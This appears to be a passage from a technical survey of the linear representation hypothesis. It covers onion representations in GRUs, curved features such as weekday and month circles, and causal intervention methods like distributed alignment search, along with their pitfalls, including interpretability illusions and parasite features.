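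Suppose that token a has the vector (1, 0) and token b has (0, 1), and that each position has 0.4 times the scale of the one before. The sequence a, b, b then becomes (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) + 0.16 × (0, 1) = (1, 0.56). To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the token with the largest coordinate, which is a, and subtracts its vector to get (0, 0.56). It then outputs b, subtracts (0, 0.4), and outputs b again. With any factor below 0.5, the next token outweighs all the later ones combined. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next. Their toy model with this design and a factor of 0.4 learned to repeat sequences perfectly in all five training runs.

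The main experiment used gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read one token at a time and update a single state vector. The GRUs had to repeat random sequences of up to nine tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 30, using the state they had reached at the end of the input. The state had between 48 and 1,024 dimensions. Even the smallest networks repeated 95% of new sequences without error.

To look for linear subspaces, Csordás and colleagues learned a rotation of the state and assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position in the sequence. They swapped the coordinates for chosen positions between two sequences and checked whether the network repeated the intended mixture. A second version assigned coordinates to pairs of neighbouring tokens. For the onion intervention, they learned a vector for each token and a scale for each position. They replaced a token by subtracting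 its scaled vector and adding the new token's scaled vector.

| Dimensions of the state | Linear, single tokens (%) | Linear, token pairs (%) | Onion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

The linear swaps failed almost completely in networks of the two smallest sizes, and the search method does not seem to be the cause. Csordás and colleagues also trained GRUs that did not receive their own previous output while repeating the sequence, which makes peeling impossible. In these networks, with 64 dimensions, linear swaps of token pairs worked 95% of the time and the onion intervention only 41%. A linear probe recovered 89% of whole sequences from them but 1% from the original networks of the same size, where a probe that peels off one token at a time recovered 97%.

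The success of the onion intervention is weaker evidence, because it also works in the largest networks, which have a separate subspace for each position. The intervention learns a different scale for every coordinate of the state, so it can roughly imitate a network that switches from one group of coordinates to another. The networks' gates, which control how much of each new token enters the state, help distinguish the two designs. In a network with 64 dimensions, the gates closed gradually and together as the sequence went on, whereas in one with 1,024, different gates closed sharply at different positions.

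None of this can be a counterexample under the containment reading. In the example with two tokens and three positions, the first coordinate takes a different value for each of the eight possible sequences: 0, 0.16, 0.4, 0.56, 1, 1.16, 1.4 or 1.56. A single line therefore contains the token at each of the three positions.

The scaling condition fails on the same example because changing the vector's length changes its meaning. The vector (1, 0) represents the token a in the first position, and multiplying it by 0.4 gives the vector for a in the second position. Addition still holds because the state is a sum of one vector per token, so the onion representation would satisfy a definition that required only a sum.

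The onion representation also does not count as linear under the readout reading. The second token is *a* when the first coordinate is 0.4, 0.56, 1.4 or 1.56, and *b* when it is one of the other four values, so no single threshold on that coordinate separates *a* from *b*. The second coordinate does not help, since it is always 1.56 minus the first.

A test has to fix the concept in advance, and the concept here is the token at a given position. The first coordinate exactly and linearly represents a different quantity, a weighted count of a's in which an a adds 1 in the first position, 0.4 in the second and 0.16 in the third. One could argue that this count is the network's real feature, but it is not the concept being tested.

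Lee and colleagues list the onion among the counterexamples to the strong form of the hypothesis, which covers all features. We learn less from it about large language models. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that onions suit sequences that a network replays in order or in reverse, but do not allow access to an arbitrary position. In their experiments, only the smallest GRUs depended on onions, and they did not test transformers. They suspect that large models could still face similar pressure, because these models must fit an enormous number of features into comparatively few dimensions.

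### Curves and the flat spaces they span

A curved feature can satisfy both of Olah's conditions, and the weekday circle may be an example. But the subspace a feature occupies gives little information about its shape. Every set of points lies in its span, the smallest linear subspace that contains it. A circle, a spiral and a figure of eight can all span the same plane.

The span can also have many more dimensions than the shape itself. As t varies, the points (t, t², t³) trace a one-dimensional curve. Any three of these points with different non-zero values of t are linearly independent, so the curve spans three dimensions. With powers up to tᵈ, it would span an entire d-dimensional activation space. The number helix is also a single curve, and it spans up to eight dimensions.

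Language model activations as a whole show a similar gap. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024) estimates that they lie on curved shapes with about ten dimensions, which span on the order of a thousand linear dimensions. The number of linear dimensions grew in proportion to the size of the activation space. A limit on linear dimension could therefore exclude a feature with a very simple shape, and could exclude it in a large model but not in a small one.

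Curving a feature's representation lets a linear readout compute more functions of the feature's value. If a feature has a value z between 0 and 1 and the activation contains only z, a linear readout can only rise or fall steadily as z increases. If the activation also contains z², the readout can compute 4z − 4z², which peaks at z = 0.5. Modell and colleagues propose this as a reason for networks to curve their features, since each layer begins with a linear map. They also found that the weekday and month circles in Mistral 7B curve through a third dimension that two-dimensional plots had hidden.

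### Matching distances along a curve

Modell and colleagues propose two hypotheses about shape that go beyond the span. They treat a feature as a set of values with a distance between any two, such as the years from 1900 to 1999 with distance measured in years. The first hypothesis is that the correspondence between values and directions is one to one and continuous. If so, a loop of values, such as the hues, should appear as a loop, and a range of years should appear as a curve without breaks or crossings.

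The second hypothesis concerns distance. Let v and v′ be the unit vectors for two values a small distance s apart. The squared distance between the vectors is 2 − 2v·v′, so if v·v′ is approximately 1 − cs² for some constant c, the distance between them is approximately √(2c) × s. Adding up many small steps shows that any path along the curve is √(2c) times as long as the corresponding path through the values, so distances along the curve should be proportional to distances between values.

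In GPT-2 Small, the order of the years along the curve matched the calendar almost perfectly, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but the distances between them were not proportional to the number of years, because recent years lay further apart. Modell and colleagues then replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910. The correlation between distances along the curve and distances on this scale was 0.99. For dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, the correlation was 0.97 without rescaling, and for colours the match was weaker.

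Two distant values with the same direction, or neighbouring values that lay far apart, would count against the first hypothesis. The second is harder to refute because the researcher chooses the distance. For any unbroken curve that doesn't cross itself, defining the distance between two years as the length of the curve between them gives a perfect match. There is an independent reason to use the logarithmic scale, since a model might need to distinguish recent years more finely, but Modell and colleagues adopted it only after the calendar scale had failed. Predicting the spacing in a model with a different release year would be a stronger test.

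These experiments also don't test the scaling condition. Modell and colleagues rescaled the activations to length 1 before measuring them, and the text-embedding model already returns vectors of length 1. The results therefore show how meaning varies with angle, but not whether it stays constant along a ray.

### Tangent spaces and a weaker hypothesis

*How to track your tangent space* proposes a test that does depend on length. If every feature is a direction with a positive strength, each activation can grow or shrink along its own ray without leaving the set of possible activations. The tangent space at an activation consists of the directions in which it can move slightly while staying in the set. On a ray, the tangent space includes the activation's own direction, so projecting the activation onto it leaves the activation unchanged. On a circle centered at the origin, the tangent space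 is perpendicular to the activation, so the projection is zero.

When an activation combines both kinds of feature, the projection separates them. Suppose Tuesday always contributes (0.62, 0.78, 0), while French contributes a vector whose strength can vary, here (0, 0, 2). The activation is their sum, (0.62, 0.78, 2). Its tangent part, (0, 0, 2), represents the language, and the remainder, (0.62, 0.78, 0), represents the day.

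In the paper, the strong hypothesis is the claim that all features are rays. The weak hypothesis adds a few terms from curved shapes, so an activation is a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + p₁ + p₂ + …, where each c is a direction, each a is the strength of that direction, and each p is a point on a curved shape. Lee and colleagues use "weak" for a different claim, that some features are directions.

This weak hypothesis is more permissive than Olah's conditions because the curved terms have no strengths of their own. If the strength of the weekday could vary, its circle would expand and contract to fill the plane. The tangent space would then include that plane, so the projection would return the weekday component unchanged, as it does for a single direction. The method therefore tests whether a feature can scale, and a multidimensional feature can pass.

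A test on a small network with 16 dimensions confirmed that the projection can separate the two kinds of feature. The network had to add numbers modulo 53 and reconstruct a list of eight numbers, most of them zero. It represented the numbers to be added on two circles, which occupied four dimensions, and the list in another eight. Keeping only the tangent part of the activations barely affected reconstruction but reduced addition to chance. With only the remainder, addition still worked but reconstruction became much worse.

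Results in three language models, Qwen 2.5 7B, OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, were less uniform. The researchers translated each part of the activation into words with the J-lens, which approximates the remaining layers with one average linear map. In Qwen, the tangent part gave better readings than the full activation on five of six sets of tests and equally good ones on the sixth, which concerned poetry. In OLMo, the remainder gave better readings for intermediate results in arithmetic, and in Llama both parts did worse than the full activation on that task.

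The advantage of the tangent part is some evidence that scalable features carry most of the readable content. But the J-lens is a linear map, so it may be poor at reading curved features that the model uses. The researchers also had to estimate the tangent space from the effects of small changes to the input tokens, and they call the split a heuristic.

An activation whose remainder holds something the network needs would be evidence against the strong hypothesis, and the addition network provides a clear case. The weak hypothesis would fail if the shapes depended on one another. For example, if the weekday circle were tilted one way in French texts and another way in English ones, the activations would not be sums of one fixed weekday shape and one language direction.

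### Concepts as regions and prototypes

A region has a boundary, which a subspace does not specify. Fel and colleagues' study of the image model DINOv3 describes concepts as regions and uses blocks of directions as the coordinates inside them. In the concept for faces, the nose and the eyes occupy different parts of the same block. All three versions of the method described the activations more briefly than methods based on single directions. Without that advantage, there would be little reason to prefer blocks.

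Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a more specific account in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, a study of an earlier image model, DINOv2. They propose that the model represents each patch of an image as a sum of mixtures of landmarks, which they call archetypes. One mixture might place the patch close to "rabbit" among the animals, another close to "brown" among the colours and a third close to "fluffy" among the textures. The weights in each mixture are never negative and add up to 1, so the mixture lies in the region that has its archetypes as corners. Only a few of the model's many regions contribute to any one patch.

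This conflicts with the idea that scaling a vector changes the intensity of its concept. If the animal region has just two archetypes, rabbit at (2, 0) and dog at (0, 2), their mixtures form the line segment between them, with an equal mixture at (1, 1). Doubling the rabbit vector gives (4, 0) and halving it gives (1, 0), and neither point is on the segment. An experiment could decide between the two accounts by pushing an activation progressively further in the rabbit direction. If rabbit is a ray, the concept should keep getting stronger. If rabbit is a corner of a region, the effect should peak near the archetype and then decline.

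Fel and colleagues support their proposal with an argument based on the model's architecture. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors from different positions, with positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer adds the outputs of its heads. The result is a sum of mixtures, as the hypothesis requires. But the vectors being averaged come from the image the model is processing, and the corners can change from one image to the next, so the argument does not show that the model has a fixed set of archetypes for animals or colours.

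They also found that mixtures of only ten archetypes per image could reconstruct the activations as well as a sparse autoencoder. Ten points span an affine subspace of at most nine dimensions, so the result may mainly show that the patches of one image vary in few dimensions, which they had also observed directly. The limit on the number of archetypes is essential, because in d dimensions d + 1 corners can enclose any bounded set of activations, just as a large enough triangle can enclose any bounded set of points in a plane.

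Another of their results is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Straight lines between patch activations soon left the part of the space where activations occur, whereas paths through neighbouring activations stayed inside it. Fel and colleagues see these paths as chains of small steps within the regions. But such regions are convex, meaning they contain the straight line between any two of their points, and a sum of convex regions is convex too. If two patches draw on the same regions, and activations fill those regions, the straight line between the patches should also stay inside. The hypothesis can explain why a line leaves if the patches draw on different regions, since a union of convex regions need not be convex. It would count against the hypothesis if lines also left between patches that draw on the same regions.

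Prototype accounts replace the region's corners with a typical point, and an activation expresses the concept more strongly the closer it is to that point. Lee and colleagues list evidence from DINOv2 and GPT-2 Large for a similar idea, representation by affinity to a centroid. The prototype view and the ray view can rank activations on the same line differently. If the prototype is at (2, 0), the points (1, 0) and (3, 0) are equally close to it and should express the concept equally strongly, but under the scaling condition (3, 0) should express it three times as strongly as (1, 0).

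## Changing the subspace and watching the model

The later layers determine whether a longer weekday vector still means Tuesday, so researchers can only find out by changing the activation and running the rest of the network. Once they have found the right subspace, they can use the same experiments to test the intervention reading of the hypothesis, which predicts that a change inside that subspace alters one concept and leaves the others unchanged.

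### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced a method that finds it by training, called distributed alignment search (DAS). The researcher starts with a guess about how the network solves a task, written as a small algorithm with named variables. For the prompt "Two days from Monday is", the algorithm might store the starting day and the number of days, then add them. DAS looks for a subspace that plays the role of one of these variables:

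1. Choose a layer, a position in the text and the number k of coordinates to swap.
2. Take two prompts, a base and a source. Rotate both activations, replace the first k coordinates of the base's with the source's, and rotate back.
3. Run the rest of the network on the result. Compare its answer with the one the algorithm gives when it takes the chosen variable from the source and everything else from the base.
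4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to make the algorithm's answer more probable, without changing the network. Repeat this for many pairs.
5. On new pairs, measure how often the network gives the algorithm's answer. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) takes a perfect score for all variables to mean that every possible intervention has the same effect on the network as on the algorithm. In practice, researchers test a sample of interventions.

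The k swapped coordinates span a linear subspace, so DAS assumes the subspace version of the hypothesis. According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), DAS tests whether the activation consists of perpendicular subspaces, one for each variable, plus a remainder that does not affect behaviour. The original method does not determine k, so researchers must try several values. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces this search with a mask of d adjustable numbers between 0 and 1, which set how much of each rotated coordinate to swap.

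### What a whole-layer swap carries along

A small network from Geiger and colleagues' paper shows why the rotation is necessary. The network has two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and should output "true" only if both are true. Its two hidden neurons hold the input pair rotated by 20 degrees, and the output is "true" when their activations add up to more than 1.8. The inputs (0, 1) give the activations (−0.34, 0.94), which add up to 0.60, and the inputs (1, 1) give (0.60, 1.28), which add up to 1.88.

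Suppose we want to take the first input from the source (1, 1) and keep the second input of the base (0, 1). Both inputs are then true, so the output should be "true". Swapping the first neuron gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to only 1.54, so the output is "false". If we first undo the rotation, the coordinates are the two inputs. Swapping the first coordinate turns (0, 1) into (1, 1), and the output is "true".

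Swapping the whole layer always gives the source's answer, so it passes any test that requires only this, as the identity matrix did with representation spaces. But it can fail a test that also requires the second input to stay the same. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0), taking only the first input from the source gives (1, 1), so the output should be "true". Swapping the whole layer also brings over the source's second input, which gives (1, 0), so the output is "false".

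There are 16 possible pairs of base and source:

| What we swap | Pairs with the right output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 |
| First neuron | 15 |
| First coordinate after undoing the rotation | 16 |
| Whole layer | 12 |

Swapping the whole layer does no better than making no swap, but it scores 75% because many pairs have the same answer whichever input changes. The pair (0, 1) and (1, 0) is the only one whose right answer differs from both the base's and the source's. An accuracy score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which pairs were tested.

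A subspace can also get a perfect score while holding more than the variable. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". Using DAS, they found a subspace that perfectly matched a variable for whether the first word implies the second. But the subspace held the identities of the two words, which determine the relation. They also found a perfect match in a network that had to decide whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, equal or unequal. There, the subspaces held only the equality relations and not the objects.

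### Moving the day around the circle

Engels and colleagues intervened on the weekday and month circles. They used 49 weekday prompts, which combined seven starting days with durations of one to seven days, and 144 month prompts, which combined twelve starting months with durations of one to twelve months. Mistral 7B answered 31 weekday prompts and 125 month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly although it also has the circles, so a model can have them without being able to calculate with them.

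The researchers changed the activations at the position of the starting day or month. At each layer, they reduced the activations to their first five principal components and fitted a linear map from these to two dimensions, so that the days landed as close as possible to evenly spaced points on a circle. To change Monday to Friday, they moved the activation to Friday's ideal point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. They tried the six other days for each weekday prompt and the eleven other months for each month prompt, which made 294 weekday interventions and 1,584 month interventions.

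In the early layers of both models, this shifted the answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation at that position. It usually worked better than replacing all five principal components and leaving the rest unchanged. The effect dropped around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the final position.

Because Engels and colleagues averaged the other dimensions, the activation at that position could take only seven values, one for each day. The experiment therefore shows that two numbers are enough for the model to identify the day. But it overwrote all 4,096 dimensions, along with anything else encoded at that position, so it does not test whether moving the point leaves other concepts unchanged.

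The experiment also doesn't show whether the plane would determine the answer if the other dimensions still encoded Monday. Engels and colleagues averaged those dimensions because the model might use them as a backup. Replacing five components without averaging had a weaker effect, which is consistent with such a backup. Each pair of prompts differed in only one value, so swapping the whole layer carried over nothing else that could spoil the answer, which is why the swap could serve as the upper bound.

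Another of their experiments addresses the scaling condition. In layer 5 of Mistral, they moved the point to 100 angles and to distances from zero to twice the circle's radius, and recorded which day the model then ranked highest. They concluded that the angle encodes the day, as Olah's definition of linearity requires.

They also tried the plane they had found without these prompts, by grouping sparse autoencoder directions. At layer 8 of Mistral, interventions in this plane put the new answer ahead of the old one by 2.01 points on average, compared with 2.58 for the plane fitted to the prompts. With the same two planes at layer 6, the autoencoder plane gave a lead of 2.32, while the fitted plane left the two answers about level. The circle is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of fitting a map to a few dozen prompts.

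### What the model does with the day

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B does not add two days to a weekday by turning a circle, even though a circle suits a cycle of seven days. They used DAS on prompts about months, weekdays and hours, and on ordinary addition. The prompts in each pair differed in both the starting value and the amount to add. For example, swapping the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce "December".

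At the final position, just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, both the starting value and the amount passed this test more than 95% of the time. Just after the feed-forward part, accuracy for the starting month was about 80 points lower, and a subspace for the answer reached 100%. So the model evidently combines the starting value and the amount in that feed-forward part. But Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer at the final position until layers 22 to 25.

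They then swapped activations between tasks, using the combined subspaces for months and addition. When they inserted the activation for "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model tended to output 14, the sum of 6 and 8, or sometimes 114. It did not output 2, the number of the correct month, February. Months prompts with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, led to different numbers. Inserting the activation for 6 + 8 into a months prompt made the model answer "February". The model apparently adds in base 10, then converts the sum to a month.

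The subspaces that carry the answer at layer 18 therefore also carry the sum, which is more specific than the month. A test that checks only whether the month changes would miss this, just as the test on "dog" and "mammal" missed the identities of the words. This is consistent with the experiments on the circle, which showed that later layers read the starting day from it but did not show how those layers add to that day.

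Feucht and colleagues tried subspaces of up to eight dimensions for weekdays and months, and eight usually worked best. But the differences between the seven weekday means span at most six dimensions, so the number of dimensions that works best in such a search is not a good estimate of how many the concept needs.

### Maps with no limit on their form

Instead of rotating the activation, one could transform it with any reversible function, swap some of the resulting coordinates and transform it back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that interchange tests become trivial if there is no limit on this function. Any algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with any network that meets the following conditions:

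- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, the function can give each input a code with a separate part for each variable. Swapping one part usually creates a code that belongs to no input. The function can map this new code to any activation it has not already used, including one that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The algorithm is then built into the function, and the network only needs to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce every output.

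To see whether such functions can be learned, Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as maps for Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. In each prompt, one person gives something to another, and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm's one variable records whether the two names reappear in the same order or in reverse.

The maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. In the largest model, an eight-layer map had nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of linear maps rose along with the model's own and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

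This suggests that linear maps depend more on what the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to see it as support for linear representations but could not justify this formally. They also found that a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so the map may have learned part of the task. When they trained nonlinear maps on one set of names and tested them on another, accuracy was low. The maps had evidently learned something about particular names instead of the order in which names occur.

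The theorem depends on being free to choose any form of map, whereas the whole-layer swap depends on being free to use any number of dimensions. When we swap every coordinate, the form of the map makes no difference, because transforming and transforming back cancel out. The theorem requires a partial swap, so that the function can determine what happens to the mixed codes. Limiting the dimension does not prevent this, since an unrestricted function can pack all the necessary information into a single coordinate.

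Allowing only rotations limits the form of the map but not the number of dimensions, so only the subspace is left to choose. By the earlier count of adjustable numbers, there is much more freedom in choosing a subspace with half the dimensions than in choosing a line, and there is no choice at all for the whole space. A linear search therefore has the most room to fit accidental patterns at intermediate dimensions.

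### False pathways in linear subspaces

Linear maps can also produce misleading results. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) describes how a swap in a linear subspace can change the output through a pathway the network does not normally use. Suppose one coordinate of the activation encodes the concept as −1 or +1, but no later layer uses it. A second coordinate is 0 for every real input, but changing it would change the output. The network computes its usual answer elsewhere.

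The base is then (−1, 0) and the source is (1, 0). Swapping only the part along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) moves the base to (0, 1). The second coordinate is no longer 0, so the output changes as though the diagonal encoded the concept. Swapping either coordinate alone, or both together, has no effect on the output because the second coordinate stays 0. So swapping along a line can change the output even when swapping the whole plane containing that line does not. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and show that it can also affect subspaces with more dimensions.

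In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that some intuitive and desirable explanations also count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the illusions observed in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their interventions. A network may well write a concept along a direction that later layers read only in part, as with the cat and happy features, where the writing and reading directions differ. Finding that later layers ignore part of a direction is therefore weak evidence against it. In the example above, it is more suspicious that the second coordinate never changes on real inputs.

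But a false pathway can also run through a direction that the network does use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. Suppose one coordinate encodes the gender of a sentence's subject (−1 for masculine, 1 for feminine) and another determines the verb (negative for "is", positive for "are"). The second coordinate is negative for both "the man" (−1, −1) and "the woman" (1, −1), so both correctly take "is".

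A linear map can multiply the difference in gender by 1.5 and add the result to the verb coordinate. A swap from "the woman" into "the man" then adds (2, 3) and gives (1, 2), so the verb becomes "are". Gender now seems to control grammatical number, although the model never uses gender to determine number. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature.

A rotation has less freedom, because a swap along one rotated coordinate has to read and write in the same direction. When the two coordinates are perpendicular, the swap can move the second coordinate by at most half the difference in the first. In this example, it could move the verb coordinate from −1 to 0 at most, just short of "are". If gender were encoded as −2 and 2, the swap could move the verb coordinate to 1, so a rotation would also find the parasite.

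Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can create a parasite feature if suitable distinguishing and steering directions exist and the inputs in each class lie close enough together. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. The first theorem also needs the network's ordinary answers to match the algorithm. If the base and the source are the same sentence about a woman, a swap changes nothing, and the model still answers "is" where the algorithm requires "are". The map can therefore control the model's answer when a swap changes the gender, but it can't make the network follow the false rule on every pair.

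The experiments rotated the activation and then applied a linear map to just two of the rotated coordinates. In Pythia 1B, this was enough to make the verb's number depend on the subject's gender. Rotations alone had a weaker and less consistent effect.

Another test examined the carry in addition, a feature that researchers had considered plausible. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it has to carry a one, because 7 + 4 is more than 9. If a swap removes the carry, the answer should change from 91 to 81. Searching with rotations found no subspace that did this, but searching with slightly more flexible maps did. But the same kind of map could also make the carry change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9, with an accuracy of at least 96.6%. No sensible method of addition would use a carry to change the answer by 7, so success with 10 is not convincing either.

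Deleting the two-dimensional subspace lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random planes left accuracy at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. The model evidently does not depend on the subspace, though it may use it a little or compensate when it is missing.

Plotting the swapped plane is another way to recognise a parasite. For real agreement between subject and verb, activations of singular sentences lay in the region where the model produces singular verbs, and those of plural sentences lay in the plural region. For the parasites, the two classes of input differed along one diagonal of the plane, while the output changed along the other.

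The weekday experiments are less vulnerable to this problem than a search with DAS. DAS optimises the effect of interventions on the answer, so it can find a steering direction. Engels and colleagues instead chose the plane by how well it represented the days, so it would contain a steering direction only by chance. That is even less likely for the plane from the sparse autoencoder.

### Which mappings should count

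Philosophers faced a similar problem in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that loose definitions of computation are trivial, because a free enough mapping can match a physical system's states to the steps of almost any program. David Chalmers responded by requiring the system's parts to have the same causal structure as the program's.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, see the theorem of Sutter, Minder and colleagues as a stronger version of this argument, because it holds even when the mapping has to respect cause and effect. In their account, a system implements an algorithm if we can redescribe the system's variables with a reversible map and then group them so that interventions on the system match interventions on the algorithm. Whether a system implements a given algorithm then depends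 on which maps are allowed.

Even so, Geiger, Harding and Icard are willing to accept unrestricted maps for a minimal notion of implementation. Anyone who knows the map can in principle control the system through the algorithm's variables, however complicated the necessary changes are. For a single system with a fixed list of inputs and outputs, they find it hard to see what more a causal explanation could offer.

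They argue for restrictions because researchers usually want to use a small sample of a system's behaviour to predict what it will do with new inputs or after further training. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes are the same, whether two faces have the same expression, and whether these two answers agree. If the child has learned a general method for comparing relations, that method should still work when arrows replace the faces. A mapping that covers only the shapes and faces already tested does not support that prediction.

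In their view, an algorithm is more likely to predict new behaviour if the mapping uses variables natural to the system itself. They think this may partly justify linear maps, because later parts of a network can easily read linearly encoded information. But they expect the right restriction to depend on the system and the task, and note that recent work has found more complex shapes in language models.

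The low accuracy on new names in Sutter, Minder and colleagues' experiment supports this view. The maps could align a model with the algorithm on familiar names, but they did not predict what would happen with new ones. By this standard, a map that works only by memorising its inputs explains little, even if its interchange accuracy is perfect.

But generalising to new words does not rule out parasites. In another experiment, Sutter, Yao and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B descriptions such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and asked for the overall sentiment. They trained a map so that swapping the subject between food and entertainment changed the sentiment. On held-out sentences with new nouns and adjectives, the swap raised the probability of the intended sentiment relative to the other by a factor of about 37. The distinction between food and entertainment and the direction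 for sentiment were both real and general, but the map had supplied the connection between them.

Transfer to another task is a harder test. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes only on ordinary addition, to recover where a sum falls in cycles of lengths such as 2, 5 and 10. They then used the probes' directions to change the sum inside prompts about months, weekdays and hours, and the answers shifted towards the matching month, day or hour. They had to make the inserted signal ten times as strong as the original, so these directions may not fully control the later computation. But the probes' training included no months and did not reward any effect on the output, so it could not have created a connection between sums and months that the model lacked.
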